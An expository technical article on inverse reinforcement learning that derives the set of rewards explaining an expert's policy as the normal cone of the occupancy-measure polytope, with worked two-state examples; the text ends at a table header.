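# Normal cones of the occupancy-measure polytope as feasible reward sets in inverse reinforcement learning

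## What does it mean for a reward to explain an expert's behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the behaviour of an agent, called the expert, and tries to infer which rewards the expert could be maximising. The observer assumes that the expert acts optimally for some reward. A reward explains the expert's behaviour if that behaviour is optimal for it. Usually a great many rewards do, and in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the set of these rewards has an exact geometric description.

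### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of the environment is a finite Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after doing so, an initial-state distribution μ0, and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. At every step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Some papers let the reward depend on the next state as well; averaging over the next state gives an r(s, a) with the same expected returns.

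A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. Following it produces a sequence of states and actions, and the discounted return of that sequence is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The value of a policy at a state is its expected return from there.

"Optimal" has two meanings in this literature. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a policy optimal if it has the highest expected return when the process starts from μ0. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) also requires that the agent cannot gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. This is equivalent to having the highest possible value in every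 state, including states that the process never reaches from μ0. The two meanings agree when μ0 has full support, meaning that every state has a positive probability of being the first. Some policy is always optimal from all states at once, so under full support a policy with less than the highest value in any state also has a lower expected return from μ0.

A small example process has two states, x and y, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and move always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 1/2, and for now the agent has a positive probability of starting in each state. A reward is then a list of four numbers, in the order (x, stay), (x, move), (y, stay), (y, move), or a point in four-dimensional space. The expert stays at x and moves at y, so it goes to x and remains there.

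We can check whether a reward explains this expert by comparing, in each state, the expert's value with the value of taking the other action once and then doing as the expert does. With the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), which pays 1 for staying at x, the expert's value at x is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Its value at y is half of that, or 1, because it gets nothing for the move and starts collecting a step later. Moving away from x once would yield 0 + 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, which is less than 2, and staying at y once would also yield 1/2, which is less than 1, so this reward explains the expert. The table gives the same calculation for other rewards.

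| Reward | Expert's value at x | Moving at x once | Expert's value at y | Staying at y once | Expert optimal from every state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| (0, −1, −1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes, tied |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, tied |

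The reward in the fourth row favours moving at y, which the expert does, but it does not explain the expert's behaviour, because an agent with that reward would go back and forth between x and y to repeat the move. Rewarding an action that the expert takes therefore does not always explain the expert's behaviour. The rewards in the first three rows all explain it, but they describe different motives: a liking for staying at x, a liking for being at x whatever the action, and a dislike of the two actions that the expert avoids.

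### The problem and its many answers

Russell (1998) named the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In the informal statement that Fischer (2012) reproduces, an observer has to determine the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the physical environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems optimise.

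For rewards that depend on the state alone, Ng and Russell found a condition that one can check by matrix arithmetic; The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, reproduces it. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ the matrix under another action a, I the identity matrix, and R the vector of state rewards. The expert is optimal from every state exactly when, for each other action a, all entries of

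(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

are at least zero. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the vector of the expert's values, and multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference in expected next-state value between the expert's action and action a. In the two-state example, write R(x) and R(y) for the two state rewards. The expert's values are 2R(x) at x and R(x) + R(y) at y. Its own action always leads to x and the other action always leads to y, so the condition comes down to 2R(x) ≥ R(x) + R(y), or simply R(x) ≥ R(y). Fully half of all state rewards explain the expert, and all that the observer has learned about such rewards is that x is worth at least as much as y.

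The zero reward makes any expert's policy optimal, because every policy then has return zero. A constant reward c does the same, since every policy then has return c/(1 − γ). In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell name this degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the observed policy, as a key issue. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture on their paper, describes the problem as a set of linear constraints with nothing to optimise, which R = 0 satisfies whatever the expert does. More data would not help, because even an observer who knew the expert's policy and the environment perfectly could not tell apart the rewards that make the policy optimal.

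To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that separates the expert's actions from the next best ones by a wide margin. They bounded the size of the rewards and added a penalty that favours rewards with few nonzero entries. Later methods used other criteria, such as maximum entropy. Metelli and colleagues treat every such method as a choice function, which maps the environment and the expert's policy to one of the rewards that fit.

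### From one reward to the whole set

Metelli and colleagues proposed studying the whole set of rewards from which the choice functions select. They call a reward feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for it (from every state, in their definition), and the set of all such rewards is the feasible reward set. They wanted to know how the recovered reward is affected by errors in the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, both of which the observer has to estimate from samples in applications. Studying the whole set let them answer this independently of the criterion used to select a single reward. If the expert really is optimal, the set also contains the expert's true reward, which a particular criterion is not guaranteed to select.

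The idea was not wholly new, since Ng and Russell had characterised all the rewards that fit a policy before choosing one, but now the whole set became the object of study. Skalse and colleagues defend a similar shift on more general grounds. They prefer to describe the ambiguity that remains under the assumptions one is willing to make, and then ask whether it matters for the purpose at hand, rather than add assumptions until only one reward is left, as researchers commonly do. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidate rewards lead to the same decision. It can do harm when someone uses the reward in a new environment, because rewards that fit the same observed behaviour may lead to different policies there, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

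Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number scales every policy's return by that number and preserves their order, so the result is also feasible. The sum of two feasible rewards is feasible too, because if no policy has a higher return than the expert under either reward, none has a higher return under the sum. For instance, the first and third rows of the table add up to (1, −1, −1, 0), which also explains the expert's behaviour. The first property makes the set of feasible rewards a cone, and the second makes that cone convex.

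### A triangle in the plane

This cone is easiest to see in two dimensions, using the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A vector c = (c₁, c₂) defines a linear function that assigns to each point (p₁, p₂) the inner product c₁p₁ + c₂p₂. Points with equal values lie on a line at right angles to c. As that line slides across the triangle in the direction of c, the last part of the triangle it touches is where the function is largest. For c = (1, 0), this is the corner (1, 0). For c = (1, 1), it is the whole sloping edge, where every point has value 1.

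*Parametric k-best alignment* (2008) defines a polytope as the convex hull of finitely many points, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. A face is the set of points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope. A face with just one point is a vertex, and a one-dimensional face is an edge. The whole polytope is also a face, because the linear function given by the zero vector has the same value at every point.

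The normal cone at a point p of the polytope is the set of all vectors c whose inner product with p is at least as large as with any other point of the polytope. Comparing p with the vertices is enough, because every other point is a weighted average of them.

At the corner (1, 0), the comparison with (0, 0) gives c₁ ≥ 0 and the comparison with (0, 1) gives c₁ ≥ c₂. The vectors that meet both conditions fill a 135-degree wedge between the directions (0, −1) and (1, 1), which are the outward normals of the edges that meet at the corner. The course notes for MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025) give the general rule that, where two boundary lines cross, the normal cone contains all sums of nonnegative multiples of the two normals. The wedge at (0, 1) is also 135 degrees wide. The wedge at the right-angled corner (0, 0) is 90 degrees wide, and in it neither coordinate of c is positive. The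 documentation for *normalFan*, a function in the computer algebra system Macaulay2, gives the same three wedges with all signs reversed because it uses inward normals.

The normal cone is smaller at a point partway along an edge. At (1/2, 1/2), the midpoint of the sloping edge, c must be perpendicular to the edge, because otherwise one end would have a larger value than the midpoint. It also cannot point into the triangle, so the normal cone is the ray of nonnegative multiples of (1, 1). At a point inside the triangle, the normal cone contains only the zero vector, because a small step in the direction of any nonzero c stays within the triangle and raises the value.

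The zero vector belongs to all of these cones, just as the zero reward fits every expert. The other vectors differ in how sharply they single out a point. One strictly inside the wedge at (1, 0) has its maximum at that corner only, while one on the wedge's border shares it with a whole edge. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* contains the general fact, for

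 polytopes of any dimension: the 2026 paper shows that a vector in the relative interior of a face's normal cone, which is the cone without its border, reaches its maximum on exactly that face.

The triangle has the same dimension as the plane that contains it, but many polytopes have a lower dimension than the space around them. If the same triangle lies flat on a table in three-dimensional space, a vertical vector gives the same value to every point of the triangle. All vertical vectors, up and down, therefore belong to the normal cone at every point, including the points inside. Constant rewards play the same role in decision processes.

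### Linear programs and their inverses

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function, called the objective, over all points that satisfy a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. For example, maximising c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ subject to p₁ ≥ 0, p₂ ≥ 0 and p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 is a linear program over a triangle. Its solutions form a face of the triangle, so they always include at least one vertex.

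An inverse linear program is the problem of finding the objectives that make a given point optimal under known constraints. In their survey *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) call the set of these objectives the inverse-feasible set. It is the normal cone at the point for a maximisation problem, and the negative of that cone for a minimisation problem, which is the form the survey uses.

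Early work in the field tested a point against every other feasible solution. A triangle requires only two comparisons, but a decision process with 20 states and two actions has 2²⁰ policies, more than a million, that choose one fixed action per state. Chan and colleagues credit Ahuja and Orlin (2001) with avoiding this enumeration. Ahuja and Orlin used the optimality conditions of linear programming to describe the inverse-feasible set with a short list of linear constraints and some auxiliary variables, so the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program.

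The classical version of the problem also has a rule for choosing an objective from the set, which is to take the one nearest to a prior guess. Suppose the observed point is the corner (1, 0), the guess is (0, 1), and distance is the larger of the changes in the two coordinates. The nearest vector in the wedge is (1/2, 1/2). It lies on the border, so the opposite corner (0, 1) is optimal under it too. A reward can explain an expert's behaviour in the same weak sense, making it optimal but no better than some other behaviour.

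Inverse reinforcement learning has this form because expected return is linear in the reward. Each state-action pair contributes its reward times the expected discounted number of visits to it. Multiplying these visit counts by 1 − γ makes them sum to one and gives the policy's occupancy measure μ, so the inner product of r and μ is 1 − γ times the expected return from μ0. For example, if the two-state process starts at y, the expert moves once and then stays at x, so its occupancy measure is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). The inner product of this measure with the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) is 1/2, which is half of the value 1 in the table.

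The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, defined by linear equations that balance visits into and out of each state. Finding an optimal policy from μ0 is a linear program over that polytope, with the reward as its objective, and finding the rewards that fit an expert is the inverse program. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the feasible reward set in this form. They also fix the scale by admitting only nonnegative rewards that sum to one, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward. Without that normalisation, the rewards that make an expert optimal from μ0 are exactly the normal cone of the occupancy polytope at the expert's occupancy measure.

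## Why do the visit frequencies of all policies form a polytope?

The occupancy measure of a policy π gives each state-action pair its share of the discounted time. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and the probabilities are those that arise from starting in μ0 and following π. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to one, so μ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. It also has a concrete reading. If the process stopped after every step with probability 1 − γ, then μ(s, a) would be the probability that the last step was action a in state s.

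From here on, the two-state example starts in x or y with probability 1/2 each. If the expert starts at x, it stays there forever, so its occupancy is (1, 0, 0, 0). If it starts at y, its occupancy is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), as before. The average of the two is (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4). The process has four deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The same calculation for each gives this table.

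| Action at x | Action at y | Occupancy measure |
|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) |
| stay | move (the expert) | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) |
| move | move | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| move | stay | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) |

The occupancy measures of randomised policies fill a quadrilateral with these four points as its corners. Every finite decision process behaves similarly, and we can see why from the equations that link the visits to different states.

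### Flow conservation

Write ρ(s) for the total occupancy of a state s over all its actions:

ρ(s) = Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

The term for t = 0 is (1 − γ)μ0(s), the contribution of processes that start in s. At any later time, the process can only be in s because it took some action a′ in some state s′ one step earlier and landed in s:

Pr(sₜ = s) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s′, aₜ₋₁ = a′),

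with the sum over all pairs (s′, a′). An arrival comes one step after the action that caused it, so it carries one more factor of γ. Summing over all t ≥ 1 therefore gives γ times the occupancy of each pair (s′, a′), weighted by its probability of leading to s. Together the two parts are

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ0(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′).

There is one such equation for each state, and these are the flow-conservation constraints. The visits to a state equal its starts plus its discounted inflow. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write all of them at once as

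(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)μ0.

E and P each have a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. The row of E for the pair (s, a) has a 1 in column s and zeros elsewhere, so Eᵀμ sums the visit frequencies μ over the actions in each state. The row of P for (s, a) contains the probabilities of each next state.

In the two-state example the constraints for x and y are

½ μ(x, stay) + μ(x, move) − ½ μ(y, move) = ¼

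½ μ(y, stay) + μ(y, move) − ½ μ(x, move) = ¼

Staying at x has the coefficient 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 because each stay is also an arrival at x one step later, which the discount halves. For the expert's occupancy (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4), the left-hand side is 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4 in the first equation and 1/4 in the second.

Adding the constraints over all states gives (1 − γ) Σ μ(s, a) = 1 − γ, because every transition leads to exactly one state. The entries of any solution therefore sum to one without a separate constraint. The derivation also holds for policies that depend on the past, so the visit frequencies of an agent with a memory, or of one that tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, satisfy the same equations.

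### From a solution back to a policy

We know now that every policy's occupancy is a nonnegative solution of the constraints. The converse also holds, and its proof shows how to find the policy. Take any μ with nonnegative entries that satisfies the constraints, and let ρ(s) again be its total at s. Wherever ρ(s) is positive, set

π(a | s) = μ(s, a)/ρ(s),

and choose the actions freely in any state where ρ(s) = 0. Then μ(s, a) = ρ(s)π(a | s) for every pair, and the constraints turn into equations for ρ alone:

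ρ(s) = (1 − γ)μ0(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′) P_π(s | s′),

where P_π(s | s′) is the probability that π takes the process from s′ to s. The true state frequencies of π solve these equations too. If there were two solutions, their difference d would equal γ times the result of passing d through the transition probabilities. Passing a vector through transition probabilities cannot increase the sum of its absolute values, so that sum would be at most γ times itself, and d must be zero. Hence ρ contains the true state frequencies of π, and μ is its occupancy measure.

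The set of all occupancy measures is therefore

M = {μ ≥ 0 : (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)μ0}.

Each equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, so M is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities. M is also bounded, because its points have entries between 0 and 1. Kallenberg's *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (1983) defines a polytope by these two properties and cites the standard theorem that such a set is the convex hull of its finitely many corners. By that theorem, M is a polytope in the sense used here so far.

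It is easy to draw for the two-state example. Write p for μ(x, move) and q for μ(y, move). The two constraints then fix the other entries as μ(x, stay) = 1/2 − 2p + q and μ(y, stay) = 1/2 + p − 2q. Requiring all four entries to be nonnegative gives

p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, 2p − q ≤ 1/2, 2q − p ≤ 1/2.

In the (p, q) plane, this is a quadrilateral. With the action at x named first, its corners are (0, 0) for stay/stay, (0, 1/4) for the expert, (1/2, 1/2) for move/move and (1/4, 0) for move/stay.

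Averaging two occupancy measures is different from averaging the action probabilities of the two policies. The average of the expert's occupancy and that of move/stay is (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8). It totals 1/2 in each state, so the policy recovered from it stays with probability 3/4 in both states. If we average the action probabilities instead, we get the policy that stays with probability 1/2 in both states, and its occupancy is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Averaging the occupancies describes an agent that tosses a coin once, at the start, and then follows one of the two policies forever. Whichever policy the coin selects, the agent stays put on most of its steps.

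### Return as an inner product

The inner product r · μ is 1 − γ times the expected return from μ0. With the start split evenly between x and y, the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the expert an expected return of 3/2, the average of its values 2 and 1, and r · μ is half of that, or 3/4. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, although it is usually a complicated ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

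Papers differ on whether the definition of the occupancy measure includes the factor 1 − γ. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, leave it out. The entries of their occupancy measure sum to 1/(1 − γ), the right-hand side of the flow constraints is μ0 rather than (1 − γ)μ0, and the inner product with the reward is the expected return. This scales the polytope by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so each reward still has its highest expected return at the same corners. The formula for recovering the policy does not change, because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator.

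Mixing the two conventions can cause errors. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) define the occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ but print a recovery formula with an extra 1 − γ in the numerator. With γ = 1/2, that formula gives action probabilities that sum to 1/2 in every state. Symbols also vary between papers. Müller and Montúfar write μ for the initial-state distribution and η for the occupancy measure.

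### The linear program and its dual

With the flow constraints in hand, we can write out the linear program for the best policy from μ0:

maximise r · μ subject to (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)μ0 and μ ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, whose solutions bound the value of the first. Here the dual has one variable v(s) for each state. Suppose that these numbers satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

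for every state and action, or (E − γP)v ≥ r in matrix form. Multiply each inequality by μ(s, a), which is not negative, and add them up. The result is

r · μ ≤ μ · (E − γP)v = v · (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ) μ0 · v,

where the last step uses flow conservation. So every such v sets a ceiling on the return of every policy, and the dual program looks for the lowest ceiling:

minimise (1 − γ) μ0 · v subject to (E − γP)v ≥ r.

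Kallenberg's monograph calls a vector v superharmonic, a term from Hordijk (1974), if it satisfies the inequalities. The optimal value function is the smallest superharmonic vector in every state. For any superharmonic v and any policy, repeatedly substituting the inequality into its own right-hand side adds up the policy's discounted rewards, while the remainder shrinks to zero. So v(s) is at least the policy's value at s. The optimal value function is itself superharmonic because in each state it equals the largest of the right-hand sides. A policy that always takes an action attaining this maximum achieves the optimal value in every state, so the two programs have the same optimal value.

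The ceiling minus the return is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of μ(s, a) times the gap between the two sides of that pair's inequality. A feasible μ and a feasible v are therefore both optimal exactly when μ(s, a) = 0 wherever the inequality is strict, a condition called complementary slackness.

For the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) in the two-state example, the inequalities are

- v(x) ≥ 1 + ½ v(x), for staying at x
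- v(x) ≥ ½ v(y), for moving at x
- v(y) ≥ ½ v(y), for staying at y
- v(y) ≥ ½ v(x), for moving at y

The first inequality gives v(x) ≥ 2, and the last then gives v(y) ≥ 1. The smallest solution is v = (2, 1), which matches the expert's values. Its upper bound is ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · 1) = 3/4, the same as the expert's r · μ. The inequalities for staying at x and moving at y hold with equality, and the other two are strict. By complementary slackness, an optimal policy puts no weight on moving at x or staying at y, so the expert's occupancy is the only optimal one.

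Recent papers usually cite Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) for the linear program over occupancies. The relevant theorem, as restated by Karwowski and colleagues, maps policies to solutions of the program and solutions back to policies. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the method to three publications from 1960, one by d'Epenoux on discounted rewards and two by De Ghellinck and Manne on the average reward per step. Manne's paper, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, uses an example from inventory control, and he remarks in the abstract that the close link between dynamic and linear programming is of interest whether or not it speeds up computation. D'Epenoux's *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* combines dynamic and linear programming for the discounted case. This older literature tends to call the program over value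 functions the primal and the program over occupancies its dual, but the names are interchangeable because each program is the dual of the other.

### Vertices are deterministic policies

Every deterministic policy gives a vertex of M, because its occupancy measure is the only point of M that maximizes the inner product with a certain reward. This reward is 0 for the actions the policy chooses and −1 for all others. An occupancy measure's inner product with it is at most 0, and equals 0 only if the measure puts no weight on the other actions. The policy recovered from such a measure agrees with the deterministic one in every state it visits, so the two have the same occupancy measure. For the two-state expert, this reward is (0, −1, −1, 0), the third row of the table of rewards in the first section.

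The occupancy measures of deterministic policies are the only vertices of M. Karwowski and colleagues prove this by decomposing the occupancy measure μ of a randomising policy. They pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions with positive weight in μ, call its occupancy δ, and subtract from μ the largest multiple αδ that leaves no entry negative. The remainder, divided by 1 − α, still satisfies the flow constraints because they are linear, and at least one entry that was positive in μ is now zero. So μ is a weighted average of δ and an occupancy with fewer positive entries. Repeating this step finitely many times expresses μ as a weighted average of deterministic occupancies. A vertex cannot be an average of other points in the polytope, so every vertex is a deterministic occupancy.

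For example, the policy that tosses a fair coin at every step has occupancy (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Subtracting one third of the expert's occupancy (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) brings the first entry to zero. Rescaling the remainder to sum to 1 gives (0, 3/8, 3/8, 1/4), which is halfway between the occupancies of move/stay and move/move. The coin-tossing policy therefore has the same occupancy as an agent that picks one of these three deterministic policies with equal probability and follows it throughout.

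To match a policy's return under one reward, it is enough to mix two deterministic policies in the right proportion, one with at least that return and one with at most that return. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to several rewards at once and to infinitely many states. They show that, for a class of processes that reach an absorbing set in finite expected time, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's returns under d different rewards.

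The link between vertices and deterministic policies depends on how the return is defined. If the return is the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum, the general linear program needs a second set of variables. Kallenberg's 2012 article gives an example with three states in which a vertex of that program corresponds to a randomised policy. The first two states both lead to the third, where one action leads back to the first state and the other to the second. At that vertex, each action in the third state has weight 1/4.

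Processes that end after a fixed number of steps behave more like discounted ones. According to *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025), each deterministic policy has its own vertex if the process is regular. Regularity ensures that every action the policy selects has a positive frequency. The policy can choose differently at each time, so the number of vertices is the number of ways to assign an action to every state, raised to the power of the number of decision times. Two states and two actions allow four assignments, so three decision times give 4³ = 64 vertices.

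### Dimension

A point of M has |S||A| coordinates, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and it satisfies |S| equations. The equations are independent. If a combination of them with coefficients v(s) had only zeros on the left, then v(s) would equal γ times an average of the values of v for every state and action. The largest absolute value of v would then be at most γ times itself, so v would be zero. The solutions of the equations therefore form a flat space of dimension

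|S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1).

M has this dimension if the process can reach every state from μ0. A policy that gives every action a positive probability then has an occupancy measure with no zero entries. A small enough step from that measure, in any direction that keeps the equations satisfied, leaves all the entries positive, so the result is still in M. A state that the process cannot reach has zero occupancy under every policy, which lowers the dimension.

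In the two-state example the dimension is 2 · (2 − 1) = 2, so M is a polygon in four-dimensional space. With 20 states and two actions, M has dimension 20 and, under full support, more than a million vertices, but 20 equations and 40 inequalities describe it completely.

### Faces are sets of allowed actions

Forbidding some actions in some states leaves the part of M where the forbidden state-action pairs have zero occupancy. If every state keeps at least one action, this part is a face because, as in the argument for vertices, a reward of 0 for allowed pairs and −1 for forbidden ones reaches its maximum only there.

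Conversely, every face can be obtained by forbidding some state-action pairs. A face is the set of optimal occupancies for some reward. Let v be an optimal solution of the dual program for that reward. By complementary slackness, an occupancy is optimal exactly when it is zero on every pair whose dual inequality is strict at v, so forbidding those pairs gives the face.

The quadrilateral has four edges, one for each entry that can be zero:

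| Edge | Entry that is zero | Policies on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| stay/stay to the expert | μ(x, move) | stay at x, anything at y |
| the expert to move/move | μ(y, stay) | move at y, anything at x |
| move/move to move/stay | μ(x, stay) | move at x, anything at y |
| move/stay to stay/stay | μ(y, move) | stay at y, anything at x |

The action probabilities form a simpler polytope. In each state, they are nonnegative and sum to one, so they lie in a simplex, which is a segment for two actions, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. A policy consists of one point from each state's simplex, and these points can be chosen independently, so the set of all policies is the product of the simplices. This product is a square for two states with two actions each, and a cube for three such states.

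Müller and Montúfar's 2021 paper proves that the map from policies to occupancy measures carries the faces of this product onto the faces of M and preserves inclusion between them. Policies that never take certain actions correspond to occupancy measures with zeros in the same places. If every policy visits every state with positive frequency, the correspondence between faces is one-to-one and preserves dimension. This condition holds if μ0 has full support, since the total occupancy of each state s is then at least (1 − γ)μ0(s). It also holds if all transition probabilities are positive and γ > 0. If some policies never visit certain states, several policies that differ only in those states can share one occupancy measure, and different faces of the product may map to the same face of M.

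When the match is one-to-one, we can determine the structure of M without calculating any occupancies. The dimension of a face is the number of allowed actions minus one, summed over all states. Its vertices are the deterministic policies that use only allowed actions, and two vertices share an edge when their policies differ in exactly one state. M has (2^|A| − 1)^|S| faces, because each state can allow any nonempty set of actions. The two-state example has 3² = 9 faces: four vertices, four edges and the quadrilateral itself.

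Mapping policies to visit frequencies changes lengths and angles, turning the square of policies into a kite in four-dimensional space. The two edges that meet at stay/stay have length √6/4 (about 0.61), and the two that meet at move/move have length √14/4 (about 0.94). Changing γ or the transition probabilities would change the kite's proportions.

The map also distorts distances along an edge. Müller and Montúfar show that if two policies differ in a single state, blending their action probabilities moves the occupancy along a straight line, but at an uneven speed. Suppose the agent always stays at x and moves at y with probability λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the occupancy travels from that of stay/stay to that of the expert, and at each λ it has covered 2λ/(1 + λ) of the distance. At λ = 1/2 it is two thirds of the way there, at (2/3, 0, 1/6, 1/6), because an agent that leaves y half the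 time spends much less time there than one that never leaves.

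## Which rewards make the expert's policy optimal?

The rewards that make the expert optimal from μ0 form the normal cone of M at the expert's occupancy measure μE. A reward r belongs to this cone if

r · (μ − μE) ≤ 0 for every μ in M,

This condition, which Kim and colleagues state in the same form, compares the expert with every other policy. Linear-programming duality replaces these comparisons with a formula for the rewards in the cone and a short set of inequalities for checking whether a given reward is in it.

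In this section the expert is deterministic and visits every state, as in the two-state example. Therefore μE(s, a) = 0 exactly when the expert does not take action a in state s. If the expert never visited a state, every action in that state would also have zero occupancy.

### From duality to a formula

Suppose that r makes the expert optimal, and let V be an optimal solution of the dual program for r. Write A(s, a) for the gap between the two sides of the dual inequality for the pair (s, a), or in matrix form

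A = (E − γP)V − r.

No entry of A is negative, and by complementary slackness A(s, a) = 0 wherever μE(s, a) > 0. Moving r to the other side gives

r = (E − γP)V − A.

The converse needs no duality. Choose any numbers V(s), and any A ≥ 0 that is zero wherever μE is positive, and let the formula define r. For every μ in M, flow conservation gives

r · μ = V · (E − γP)ᵀμ − A · μ = (1 − γ) μ0 · V − A · μ.

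Every policy's return is (1 − γ) μ0 · V − A · μ, and the first term is the same for all policies. The product A · μ is never negative and is zero for the expert, so no policy has a higher return than the expert.

The normal cone at μE therefore consists of all sums of

- a vector from U, the subspace of all rewards (E − γP)φ, which give every policy the same return from μ0
- nonnegative multiples of the vectors −e(s, a) for the pairs with μE(s, a) = 0, where e(s, a) has a 1 in the position of (s, a) and zeros elsewhere.

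Each constraint that holds with equality at μE contributes its normal vector to this sum. A flow constraint is an equation, so its normal can appear with either sign, as the vertical vectors do for the triangle lying flat on a table. The constraint μ(s, a) ≥ 0 is an inequality, so it contributes only its outward normal −e(s, a), as each side of the triangle does at a corner.

For the two-state example, the vectors in U are

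φ(x) · (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2) + φ(y) · (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1),

and the one-sided vectors are (0, −1, 0, 0) for moving at x and (0, 0, −1, 0) for staying at y. We can build the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) from these pieces. The dual solution from the previous section is V = (2, 1), and putting these numbers in place of φ(x) and φ(y) gives (1, 3/2, 1/2, 0). Subtracting 3/2 for moving at x and 1/2 for staying at y leaves (1, 0, 0, 0).

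Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a more general result (Theorem 4.5). In their setting, the agent may have to keep certain expected costs within fixed limits, and its objective may include a convex penalty on the occupancy measure. Each limit that the expert reaches adds its cost vector to the cone as another one-sided direction. Without limits or a penalty, their formula is the one above.

An example from the literature shows that limiting an agent's choices can enlarge the set of rewards that make its behaviour optimal. A process has one state and two actions, so the occupancy measure is the pair of action probabilities, and the agent takes the second action with probability 3/4. If the agent can choose any probabilities, this behaviour is optimal only when both actions have the same reward. But if a safety rule caps the probability of the second action at 3/4, the behaviour is optimal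 whenever the second action's reward is at least as high as the first's. An observer who does not know about the cap would conclude that the agent is indifferent, even if it prefers the second action.

### Values and losses

Written out for a single pair, the formula is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a).

For the expert's own actions A is zero, and the formula turns into

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

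where π(s) is the expert's action in s. This is the Bellman equation for the expert's policy, and its only solution is the expert's value function. For any other action, A(s, a) is the expert's value at s minus the value of taking a once and then returning to the expert's policy. It is the loss from a single deviation, or minus the advantage. So a reward lies in the cone exactly when no single deviation gains anything in any state. For an expert that visits every state, optimality from μ0 is therefore the same as optimality from every state, even if the process never starts in some of them.

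Every reward, inside the cone or not, has exactly one such V and A, with A zero on the expert's actions. V gives the expert's values, and A gives its losses from deviating. In the two-state example, V(x) = 2r(x, stay) and V(y) = r(x, stay) + r(y, move). The rewards from the first section decompose as follows.

| Reward | V(x) | V(y) | Loss from moving at x | Loss from staying at y | In the cone? |
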